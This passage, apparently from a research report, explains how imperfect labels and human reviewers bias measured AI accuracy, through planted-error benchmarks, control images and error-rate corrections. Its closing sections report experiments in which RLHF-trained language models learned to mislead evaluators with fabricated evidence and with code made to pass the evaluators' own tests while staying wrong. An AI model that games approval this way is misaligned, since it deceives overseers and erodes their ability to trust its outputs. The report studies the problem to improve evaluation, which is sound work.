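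| Prevalence | Measured recall, labels with 90% specificity | Measured specificity, labels with 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 99% |
| 30% | 81% | 96% |
| 70% | 96% | 81% |
| 90% | 99% | 53% |

In 10,000 cases at 10% prevalence, labels with 90% specificity include 900 false positives alongside the 1,000 true positives, so a perfect AI's measured recall is 1,000/1,900, or 53%. The paper's abstract gives this figure for labels with 95% specificity, which would actually produce 69%. The study does not cover precision, but a perfect AI's measured precision equals the labels' recall at every prevalence.

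Real labels can be about this inaccurate. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records and Its Impact on Machine Learning* compared hospital records of diabetes in pregnancy with a second source. About 10% of the women had the condition. The hospital records missed 14.3% of the cases and wrongly listed the condition for only 2.3% of the other women, yet 18.5% of the positive labels were false. A perfect model would have a measured recall of 81% and precision of 86% against those labels.

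For an AI that makes errors, the scores also depend on how those errors overlap with the labels' errors. The widest range that Chavoshi and colleagues report for recall is 37 percentage points. It occurs at 10% prevalence, for an AI with 95% recall and specificity and labels with 90% recall and 95% specificity. These inputs give the following scores:

| | True value | Least overlap | Independent errors | Most overlap |
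|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 63% | 65% | 100% |
| Specificity | 95% | 94% | 94% | 99% |
| Precision | 68% | 61% | 63% | 96% |

The labels contain 450 false positives. If the AI's errors overlap with the label errors as much as possible, the AI repeats all 450 and also flags all 900 of the labels' true positives. If the errors overlap as little as possible, the AI repeats none of the false positives, and all 50 of its misses are cases that were correctly labeled positive.

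Chavoshi and colleagues also ran 5,000 random trials for each setting. Most of the measured scores were too low, and they conclude that underestimation is likely under realistic labelling errors. However, they assumed that errors were independent, which put measured recall near the bottom of its possible range. They list this assumption as a limitation. Errors may well overlap more in practice, since the radiologist and the AI look at the same image.

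Sometimes the direction of the bias is certain. At 10% prevalence, if the labels' specificity is below 95%, an AI with 95% recall and specificity will have a measured recall below 95%, however much its errors overlap with the labels' errors, because it has too few false positives to match all of those in the labels.

### Working back from the labels to the truth

An evaluator needs to work out the possible true scores from the measured ones, whereas those ranges give the possible measured scores for a known true recall. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) does this using partial identification, a method from economics that finds every value of an unknown quantity consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. The main assumption here is that the annotator's recall s_H and false-alarm rate f_H are known.

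Suppose the annotator calls n_H of N cases positive. The number of truly positive cases is then:

P = (n_H − f_H N) / (s_H − f_H)

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* uses the same correction to estimate the share of a model's answers that are correct. Once we know P, we can compute the number of positives the annotator missed, M = (1 − s_H)P, and the number of false alarms, F = f_H(N − P).

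What remains unknown is X, the number of true positives that the AI flagged. Let n_both be the number of cases that both flagged, n_AI the number that only the AI flagged, and n_neither the number that neither flagged. Then:

lowest X = max(0, n_both − F) + max(0, M − n_neither)

highest X = min(n_both, n_H − F) + min(n_AI, M)

At worst, the AI repeated as many of the annotator's false alarms as possible and found as few of the missed positives as possible. The number of missed positives it found, which is the second term of the lowest X, is zero unless the annotator missed more positives than there are cases that neither flagged. At best, the AI repeated as few false alarms as possible, and the cases that only the AI flagged include as many of the missed positives as possible.

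True recall is X/P and true precision is X/(n_both + n_AI), so the two rise and fall together. Obradović proves that the resulting limits on recall cannot be narrowed without further assumptions or data.

### A thousand cases

Suppose human annotators label 100 of 1,000 cases positive. All 100 are truly positive, but they make up only 80% of the true positives, so there are 125 in total and the annotators missed 25. The AI flags 90 of the 100 cases the annotators labeled positive and 30 other cases.

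| | Measured | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90/100 = 90% | 90/125 = 72% | 115/125 = 92% |
| Precision | 90/120 = 75% | 90/120 = 75% | 115/120 = 96% |

The lowest values apply if all 30 extra flags are false alarms. The highest apply if 25 of the 30 are the positives the annotators missed. The annotators' recall of 80% lies inside the AI's range, so the AI's recall could be higher or lower than theirs.

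Suppose someone rechecks the 30 extra flags without error and finds 10 true positives. The AI has then found 100 of the 125 positives, so its recall is 80%. Its precision is 100/120, or 83%. The annotators also missed 15 of the 25 positives that the AI missed. An evaluator who corrected the labels but ignored the annotators' miss rate would count only 110 positives and report a recall of 91%.

### Varying the human miss rate

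The 15 shared misses come from the assumption that annotators miss 20% of positives. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI, recommends testing how results change under alternative assumptions about the labels. For the same 1,000 cases, different miss rates give these results:

| Human miss rate | True positives | Limits on recall | Limits on precision | Recall if the recheck finds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
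| 0% | 100 | 90% | 75% | Impossible |
| 10% | 111 | 81–91% | 75–84% | 90% |
| 20% | 125 | 72–92% | 75–96% | 80% |
| 30% | 143 | 63–84% | 75–100% | 70% |
| 50% | 200 | 45–60% | 75–100% | 50% |

The recheck shows that precision is 83%, whatever the annotators' miss rate, because every case the AI flagged now has a reliable label. It also found 10 positives that the annotators had missed, so they missed at least 10 of 110, or 9%. Recall is still uncertain because the 870 cases that nobody flagged may contain more.

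As with the dental X-rays, the miss rate has to come from outside the comparison, for example from a test of the annotators on cases with known answers. It may also differ between groups of patients. *TRIAGE* warns that a model can appear accurate for a group that doctors have historically underdiagnosed, because it reproduces the doctors' bias.

Adding more AI raters does not remove the need for outside information. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove that if language models' errors may overlap in any way, the answers from any number of models are, on their own, compatible with every prevalence from 0% to 100%. This is because the same answers could have occurred even if they were unrelated to the truth. Assuming that positive cases get at least as many positive answers as negative cases do does not narrow this range.

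Error rates measured on verified cases help narrow the limits. In one example, experts judged 65% of 1,000 texts toxic, and GPT-4 flagged 56.2%. If GPT-4 flags at least 79.5% of toxic texts, no more than 56.2/79.5 = 70.7% of the texts can be toxic. If it also leaves at least 87.1% of non-toxic texts unflagged, at least 49.7% of the texts must be toxic. Allowing for sampling error in those two rates widens the limits to 46.8% and 74.4%.

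### A rapid test for COVID-19

Obradović applied the method to BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test. The reference was a PCR test, which rarely gives false positives but misses some infections. The manufacturer's study covered 460 people with symptoms, of whom 117 tested positive by PCR. BinaxNOW was positive for 99 of those 117, so its measured recall was 84.6%. It was also positive for five people who tested negative by PCR.

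If PCR finds 90% of infections and gives no false positives, 130 people were infected. In that case, BinaxNOW found between 99 and 104 of them, so its true recall was between 76% and 80%. Its measured precision was 95%, and its true precision was between 95% and 100%. The FDA had asked for an estimated recall of at least 80%, which the test reaches only at the top of its range. Public statements had quoted an interim result of 91.7%.

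The range is only four points wide because only five people had a positive BinaxNOW result and a negative PCR result. In an independent study of 929 people with symptoms, two people had that combination, and the limits are 73.7% and 74.4%.

Obradović narrows some of the limits further by assuming a "tendency to wrongly agree": when the reference misses a case, the new test is at least as likely to miss it as to find it. In the 1,000-case example, the AI would then have found at most half of the 25 missed positives, and the upper limit on its recall would fall from 92% to 82%. The assumption would be reasonable for an AI that uses the same images as the annotators and learned from their labels. For 877 people without symptoms, the same assumption lowers BinaxNOW's upper limit from 71% to 67%, with a lower limit of 62%.

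The argument for this assumption is also a reason to doubt the 90% figure for PCR. Obradović reasons that PCR mostly misses infections when the swab has picked up no virus, in which case BinaxNOW will probably miss them too. One of the two studies behind the 90% figure looked for misses by retesting the original samples with other PCR tests, which would also be negative if the swab had picked up no virus. PCR's recall may therefore be lower than 90%. If it could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, the limits for the manufacturer's study widen to 68% and 80%.

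Obradović also finds that BinaxNOW's measured recall is higher than its true recall whenever PCR's recall is below 100%. If PCR's recall is above about 95%, this conclusion depends on the tendency to wrongly agree. Without that tendency, all five extra positives could be real infections, and true recall could slightly exceed the measured 84.6%.

### When the limits are too wide

Even a few human false alarms can make the limits much wider when positives are rare. The table repeats the 1,000-case example with the same labels and a human recall of 80%.

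| Human false-alarm rate | Limits on recall | Limits on precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72–92% | 75–96% |
| 1% | 71–99% | 68–94% |
| 2% | 70–100% | 60–85% |

At 2%, about 18 of the annotators' 100 positives are false. The AI may then have flagged every truly positive case, so the upper limit on recall is 100% and no longer informative.

The limits are wider still for the AI with 95% recall in the simulation by Chavoshi and colleagues. With independent errors, it would flag about 878 of the 1,350 cases labelled positive. An evaluator who knew the labels' exact error rates could work out that 450 of those 1,350 were false alarms, but not how many of the 450 the AI had flagged, so its true recall could be anywhere from 43% to 98%. Assuming independent errors would give the correct figure of 95%, but a much worse AI that shared the labels' false alarms could produce the same counts.

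Uncertainty about the annotators' error rates widens the limits too. If the 80% human recall came from a test on 100 known positives, its 95% confidence interval would run from 71% to 87%. Across that interval, the AI's recall in the example with no false alarms could be anywhere from 64% to 92%, before allowing for sampling error in the comparison itself.

Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision it has to support. The original limits of 72% and 92% are enough to reject the AI if a clinic requires a recall of 95%. If the clinic requires 80%, the limits are not enough to decide, but rechecking the 30 extra flags would show whether the AI meets the requirement, which it does if at least 10 of them are real.

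## Planted mistakes and control images: testing with answers known in advance

The limits on an AI's true recall depend on how many positive cases the annotators miss. To measure that, an evaluator needs cases whose correct labels are already known, and can get them by planting mistakes or by collecting items that earlier checks have settled. Testing the AI on these cases measures its recall without relying on annotators, so a positive case that both the AI and the annotators would miss still counts as a miss. Mixing the cases in with the items that annotators label measures how often the annotators are wrong.

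### Ninety planted mistakes

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated table entries. Their checker first lists suspected mistakes, then removes those that look like false alarms. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper across 2,500 papers from three leading venues.

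To measure precision, the researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 papers where the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

Calculating recall also requires knowing how many mistakes the checker missed. Someone could search the 60 papers for them, but could overlook the same mistakes as the checker. All 263 confirmed mistakes were still in the papers after peer review.

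The researchers therefore planted mistakes in five of their own papers. They made three copies of each paper, put six mistakes into each copy, and ran the checker three times on every copy. On average it found 60.0% of the 90 planted mistakes.

| Type of mistake | Recall on planted mistakes | Share of all flags in the 2,500 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics or formula | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Table or figure | 61.9% | 9.3% |
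| Text | 55.9% | 31.4% |
| Cross-reference | 53.8% | 5.3% |

With only 90 mistakes split among four types, the differences in recall between types could be due to chance. The mix of types has little effect on overall recall. If precision is the same for every type, reweighting the planted mistakes to match the mix in published papers gives a recall of about 62%.

It matters more whether the planted mistakes are as hard to find as natural ones. If they are, published papers contain about 4.66 × 0.832/0.60 = 6.5 mistakes each. If the checker finds only 30% of natural mistakes, they contain about 13 each.

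### Why precision still needs a human judge

The planted copies cannot be used to measure precision, because the original papers already contained mistakes. When the checker flags something that nobody planted, the flag may be a false alarm or a real mistake. In this study, the researchers decided which it was themselves. They knew what the checker had flagged, which may have influenced them. If they shared a misconception with GPT-5, they would have counted a false alarm as a real mistake.

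Some of the reviewers' confirmations are more than opinions. One flag concerned a theorem that a certain kind of neural network never gives two different graphs the same representation. The reviewer constructed two different graphs that get the same representation, so the theorem is false as stated.

Many of the checker's false alarms were also of a kind that people are unlikely to repeat. In one case, the software that converted the PDF to text dropped a square root, so the checker flagged the formula as wrong, but anyone reading the original page can see the square root. The checker and the reviewers agreed less about which mistakes were important. Of the confirmed mistakes, the checker rated 76 as substantive and the reviewers rated 86, but they agreed on only 62.

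The 83.2% precision comes from papers with at least one potentially substantive flag, which make up 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue. Precision could differ in the other papers.

### OpenAI's code critics

OpenAI had already compared planted and natural errors in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The company trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticize computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded an explanation of each. They were also supposed to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

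A second test set contained bugs that ChatGPT had produced on its own and that a contractor had noticed during routine rating. These bugs were less severe than the inserted ones and easier for people to spot. Because a person had already caught every bug in this set, the result doesn't show that natural bugs are easier to spot in general.

The choice of test set could affect which critic looked better. One version of CriticGPT missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT, but its criticisms could be less complete than ChatGPT's on natural bugs. Most of this version's training data came from code with inserted bugs, and it had learned to leave out types of error that were rare there. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers measured whether a criticism mentioned the known bug for inserted bugs, but whether it left out any serious problem for natural ones. ChatGPT had also had more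 training.

OpenAI later put an AI code reviewer into everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that it reviews every code change proposed inside the company, and that this use revealed complexities that fixed benchmarks had missed. More than 80% of developers' reactions were positive, but those reactions don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed.

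### Are planted mistakes easier to find?

Recall on a test set is an average over its easy and hard items. Suppose an AI finds 90% of easy mistakes and 30% of hard ones. If half of the planted mistakes are easy, its recall on them is 60%. Its recall on natural mistakes is 42% if a fifth of those are easy, and 78% if four fifths are. Recall on the planted mistakes equals recall on the natural ones only if both sets have the same share of easy mistakes.

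The cleanest comparison of real and planted bugs comes from *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), which had 12 language models review circuit designs written in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. For 42 designs, it included a correct version, a version with a real bug that a language model had made while writing the code, and a version with a planted bug that changed a single operator. Mahmud used simulation rather than human judgement to confirm which versions worked.

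| | Bugs reviewed | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs | 504 | 28 | 94.4% |
| Planted bugs | 504 | 9 | 98.2% |

The models missed real bugs three times as often as planted ones in the same designs. Mahmud suggests that this is because a swapped operator is a single visible change, whereas a language model's own bug is part of code generated to look right. The planted bugs also provided no new information about false alarms, because both comparisons used the same correct versions. The models rejected 22% of these correct versions in one comparison and 21% in the other.

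*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much larger gap. The best model had an F1 of 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real code changes. But the changes with planted bugs had a median length of five lines, compared with 117 for the real ones. The researchers also located the real bugs automatically from what the eventual fixes changed, which included reformatting and other unrelated edits. These results therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from the bugs themselves.

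Planted items can also be recognisable as planted. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools for detecting faulty citations. For four of its 14 types of fault, 80% of the faulty citations were altered copies of real entries, while 95% of the valid ones came from real bibliographies. About 40% of the measured separation between faulty and valid citations came from how the entries were made rather than from their content. An evaluator can reduce this problem by using the same process to make harmless edits to the unaltered items. McAleese and colleagues checked for the problem by training classifiers to recognise code that contractors had tampered with. Small models did poorly at this, which suggests that the edits left no obvious trace.

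Another approach is to plant errors that undermine a paper's key claims, as *FLAWS* (2025) did in 623 papers using language models. The instructions required each error to fit its surroundings and to be detectable from the text alone. But a natural error, such as a wrong measurement, may leave no trace in the text, and recall on this set can't cover errors of that kind.

The result also depends on what counts as finding a mistake. *ProReviewer* (2026) gave AI reviewers 115 papers with one planted error each, and the best reviewer caught 27%. An error counted as caught only if the final review listed it as a weakness, and some reviewers noted the error while working but left it out of the review. A lenient rule can instead overstate how many mistakes a system finds. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of Mahmud's buggy designs as buggy, but identified the defect in only 41%. On a planted test that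 accepts any complaint about the item, the model would score 74%.

### Natural errors that somebody eventually found

Instead of planting artificial mistakes, researchers can collect real ones that were discovered later. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, gathered 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions in 83 papers. The best model at the time found 21.1% of them.

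A year later, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, used 29 of these errors, all in equations or proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%). Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and checks each at length, found 26 (89.7%, 95% confidence interval about 73% to 98%). These percentages are not directly comparable with the 21.1%, because many of the other errors were in figures and the original grading was stricter.

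Such a collection contains no errors that everyone has missed, so recall measured on it may be too high, as it was for the Norwegian screening AI on the cancers that radiologists had found.

Measured precision, by contrast, can be too low. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested AI verifiers on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. The verifiers missed roughly 40% of the recorded errors and also flagged several places per paper that matched no recorded error. Some of those flags may be real errors that the authors never noticed, so counting them all as false alarms gives a lower limit on precision.

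### Control images for the annotator

*Hard or Mislabeled?*, a November 2026 study, used known answers to test a human annotator. It examined ImageNet-Hard, a test set of 10,980 images that the AI model CLIP had misclassified even when researchers zoomed in on 324 different parts of each image.

About half of these images come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have relabelled since its release. According to the newer labels, none of the accepted answers is correct for 32% of the ImageNet images in the test set. For the other half, which includes sketches and ObjectNet photographs, one volunteer judged a sample of 200 without seeing any model's output. The volunteer could decide on 143 images and judged the labels wrong for 41% of those. Combining the two halves gives about 36% wrong labels.

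The volunteer's error rates came from 30 control images mixed in with the rest. Two earlier relabellings agreed that 15 of these had correct labels and 15 had wrong ones. The volunteer marked one of the wrong labels as unclear, accepted 4 of the other 14 (29%), and rejected none of the correct ones. Twenty other images appeared twice. The volunteer gave a definite answer both times on 12 of them, and the two answers always matched, so the repeats alone would not have revealed that the volunteer was missing wrong labels.

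### Correcting for known error rates

The correction for these misses is the same calculation that gave the number of truly positive cases for labels extracted from radiology reports, now written with shares. Here a positive case is a wrong label. Let q be the share of all labels that the rater flags, TPR the share of wrong labels that the rater flags, and FPR the share of correct labels that the rater flags. The true share of wrong labels, θ, is then:

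θ = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose 50 of 200 labels are wrong, and a rater flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. The rater flags 40 + 15 = 55 labels, or 27.5%. Correcting for the two flag rates gives (27.5 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 25%, the true share of wrong labels.

The volunteer's TPR on the controls was 10/14, or 71%, and the FPR was 0%. The correction therefore raises the 41% to 57%, and the estimate for all of ImageNet-Hard from 36% to 44%. With so few controls, the 95% interval around the 57% runs from 40% to 90%. The volunteer rejected none of the 15 correct labels, but the true FPR could still be as high as 18%, which would lower the 57% to 43%. An evaluator with so few controls could instead report results for a range of miss rates, as with the radiology labels.

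The correction doesn't show which labels are wrong, so an evaluator would still need the upper and lower limits described for radiology reports to judge an AI's true recall.

### When the correction becomes unstable

The study also used two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On ImageNet-A, another set of images that a model had misclassified, both rejected 4.0% of 600 labels. The volunteer had reached a decision on 140 of these images and found 14 wrong labels. Both judges rejected one of those 14, along with two labels that the volunteer had accepted.

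With the volunteer's answers as the truth, the judges' TPR is 1/14 = 7.1% and their FPR is 2/126 = 1.6%. The corrected share of wrong labels is (4.0 − 1.6)/(7.1 − 1.6), or 43%, with an interval from 16% to 70%. The volunteer had judged only 10% of the labels wrong.

The trouble comes from dividing by the difference between TPR and FPR, which is less than 0.06, so the correction multiplies any error in q by 18. The judges flagged 2.1% of the 140 images, and with that figure the correction returns the volunteer's 10%. They flagged 4.0% of the full sample, and that increase accounts for the entire jump to 43%.

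One image more or less among the 14 would have had a similar effect. The table keeps the 4.0% flag rate and the two false alarms:

| Wrong labels flagged, of 14 | TPR − FPR | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.02 | Impossible (negative) |
| 1 | 0.06 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 12% |

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that TPR must exceed FPR, but a small excess is not enough for a precise estimate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites the result that the estimate's variance grows with the inverse square of the difference between the two rates, so halving the difference quadruples the variance. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge with a recall of about 20% that flagged nothing in one set of conversations. For that set, the correction gives an estimate of zero or less, however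 many defects the conversations contain.

More controls reduce sampling error, but they don't remove the bias that arises when the rater's error rates on the controls differ from those on the items of interest. *Hard or Mislabeled?* tested this with ImageNet-Hard images, 32.4% of which had wrong labels. The estimate of that share was exactly right when it used error rates measured on a random sample of ImageNet images, but it was 5.8% and 14.1% with error rates measured on two sets of difficult images.

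The volunteer's controls may not have been representative either. They were ImageNet photographs on which two relabellings agreed, so they were probably easier than average, and they included no sketches. For ObjectNet, the correction raises the share of wrong labels from 66% to 92%, which is hard to believe because those labels record which object someone photographed. More likely, the volunteer rejected correct labels on ObjectNet images, which, judging by the controls, never happens.

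*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns of the same problem when harder items cause more labelling errors and the error rates come from a validation set chosen for convenience. Error rates can also depend on which AI system produced the items. Fiedler tested a judge on two models' answers to biology questions, and the difference between the judge's TPR and FPR was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Applying the judge's error rates for one model to both could make the less accurate model look better, and make that wrong result look reliable.

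### Choosing test images because models failed on them

ImageNet-Hard has so many wrong labels largely because its creators looked for hard-to-recognise images by keeping those that CLIP got wrong. A model that recognises an object correctly is still marked wrong if the label is wrong, so this method collects mislabelled images along with hard ones.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* measured how often misclassified images have wrong labels, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Wrong labels made up 11.1% of the full set, 28% of the images that a single older model misclassified, and 61% of the 1,892 images that all 66 tested classifiers misclassified. The study's counts imply that about 21% of all wrongly labelled images were misclassified by all 66 classifiers, compared with under 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

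Keeping only the images on which a model is marked wrong also removes the errors it shares with the labels. When the model repeats a wrong label, its answer counts as correct and the image is discarded. The wrong labels that remain are ones the model did not repeat, and these lower its score instead of raising it. A few such labels can have a large effect. Six of Mahmud's original 120 "buggy" designs turned out to have no logic error, and those six accounted for half of all the bugs that the models had apparently missed.

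The penalty can be large for other models too. The study took 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had misclassified and tested 36 other models on them. These models averaged 22% accuracy, and about half of their errors were on images with wrong labels. Their accuracy was 44% on the 444 images that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled object. Some of that gain may be because single-object images are easier to classify.

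A model that played no part in the selection can still share errors with the labels that remain. On ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet images, adding the relabellers' answers to the accepted ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. But this scoring still accepted the original labels even when they were wrong. When the study left out images without any ImageNet object and accepted only objects the relabellers found, accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained about nine points from answers previously marked wrong and lost about eight from answers that had matched a wrong label.

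ImageNet-A is an exception to the pattern. It also consists of images that a model had misclassified, yet the volunteer found wrong labels on only 10% of the decided images, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. People had reviewed the misclassified images and kept only those that clearly showed a single object, which probably removed many of the wrong labels.

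## People judging answers a language model has already given

Control images show how often an annotator is wrong, but that rate can change with what the annotator is shown. To score a language model, evaluators often ask people to read its answers and mark each one right or wrong. A wrong answer that a reviewer accepts is a shared error, and showing reviewers the model's answer can itself cause such errors, because they tend to accept an answer they see before forming their own. A model trained to win people's approval may also have learned to make mistakes that people don't notice.

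### Accepting a suggestion instead of checking it

When survey researchers sorted written replies, such as job descriptions, into numbered categories, they could check the work in two ways. In dependent verification, a second coder sees the first coder's choice and corrects it if necessary. In independent verification, the second coder doesn't see the first choice. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports that dependent verification finds too few errors. Independent verification finds more, but it costs more, is harder to run and introduces errors of its own.

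*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) applies the same framework to people reviewing AI output. It gives four reasons people accept wrong suggestions: they save effort, rely on shortcuts, trust sources they like, and expect a system's output to follow some logic. Accepting wrong suggestions in this way is often called automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it.

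Beck and colleagues tested this on 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value for a particular year "according to the AI", and had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves to control the errors. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Of the other seven, which the researchers used for scoring, four were wrong. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and half were offered a bonus if they finished in the most accurate 10%.

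| Error in the suggested value | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or emissions category | 77% |
| Value that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these errors people would have made alone. About 18% of participants accepted a number with wrong digits that someone copying from the table would almost never have written down, so the suggestions probably caused those errors. The 69% who accepted a value that broke the definitions may have misunderstood the definitions even without a suggestion.

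Suppose an AI extracts 1,000 values and gets 100 wrong, and reviewers accept all the correct ones. Its true accuracy is 90%, but its measured accuracy is 91.8% if all the errors are wrong digits and 96.9% if they all break the definitions. Reviewers can also reject correct answers. On one table where the suggestion was correct but the reason was technical, only 21% of participants accepted it.

Participants who had to type in the right value rejected fewer wrong suggestions and fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but that difference disappeared in a regression that included participants' characteristics. Accepting more suggestions of either kind raises the AI's score, because every suggestion that a reviewer leaves alone counts as a success. An evaluator could therefore raise a system's measured accuracy by making corrections more laborious, without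 making the labels less accurate overall.

Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference, but attitudes to AI did. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, may overlook errors when they review systems themselves.

### How far suggestions can raise a score

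*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) included a group of annotators who saw no model suggestions. Annotators labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York with themes from a list of 20. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when its output was scored against labels from people who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 when the same output was scored against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's own suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The suggestions did not save time.

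GPT-4's suggestions also made the annotators look more reliable. Without suggestions, all five annotators chose only 8% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When GPT-4's choices were highlighted in advance, all five chose 38% of them. An evaluator who used agreement between annotators to check the labels would have mistaken the influence of the suggestions for reliability.

It isn't clear how much of the rise in F1 comes from error, because these themes are open to interpretation. Unaided annotators applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while those who saw suggestions applied it to 19. The second group may have accepted wrong suggestions, or the suggestions may have helped them notice a theme they had overlooked. In either case, 0.79 doesn't measure how well GPT-4 agrees with people who work without it.

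Experts also change correct answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 assessments and made 38 correct ones wrong. If the final answers had been the reference standard, the AI's errors in those 38 cases would have counted as successes. Time pressure didn't change how often experts gave up a correct answer, but it made the resulting errors larger.

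### Training a model on approval

The second problem can arise even if the reviewer doesn't particularly trust AI. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Training therefore doesn't penalise the kinds of mistake that people overlook, and it rewards confident arguments for wrong answers if those arguments impress people.

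*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which people judged the output of two small open models. One model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases.

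For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on chatbot users' preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
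| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot users' preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained question-answering model's wrong answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model produced code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one case, the original model's faulty program passed 58% of the full set of tests, and an evaluator found the fault by reading the code. The trained model's program passed only 33% of the full set, but it passed all three tests the evaluator wrote.

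### Approval rises while accuracy stays at 60%

Suppose three versions of a model each answer 1,000 questions and get 600 right. Reviewers accept 90% of the correct answers from every version, but they accept more of the wrong ones from each new version.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted, of 600 | 540 | 540 | 540 |
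| Share of wrong answers accepted | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 400 | 60 | 120 | 200 |
| Approval, used as measured accuracy | 60% | 66% | 74% |
| Approved answers that are correct | 90% | 82% | 73% |

Version 1's approval rate equals its true accuracy only because reviewers accepted 60 wrong answers and rejected 60 correct ones. By version 3, the approval rate is 14 points above true accuracy, and an approved answer is less likely to be correct than before.

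Correcting for known error rates can make the accuracy estimate worse if those rates were measured on a different version's answers. Applying the reviewers' error rates from version 1 to version 3 would give a corrected accuracy of (74 − 15)/(90 − 15), or 79%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 74%. Rates measured again on version 3 give (74 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 60%.

### Hard questions and persuasive answers

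In the forest example, haze hid some clearings from both the AI and the annotator, and training the AI couldn't thicken the haze. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, however, training made the model's errors harder to see. They calculated acceptance rates only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise in acceptance. These errors also differ from those a model inherits from its training labels, because here the answer itself affects the label it receives.

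The share of wrong answers that reviewers accept can rise even if a model has not become more persuasive. Suppose a model makes 300 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers accept 10% of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones. They accept 110 of the 400, or 28%. If a better model makes only 100 obvious errors and the same 100 subtle ones, reviewers accepting errors at the same rates would accept 90 of the 200, or 45%. The overall rate rises only because the model makes fewer obvious errors, and reviewers accept fewer wrong answers in total. Comparing the same questions before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did, avoids this confusion.

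### Does the effect hold for newer models?

The main objection to the 2024 experiment is that its training setup kept the models from learning to answer correctly, though they could still learn to sound correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text. The reward models didn't see the passages at all.

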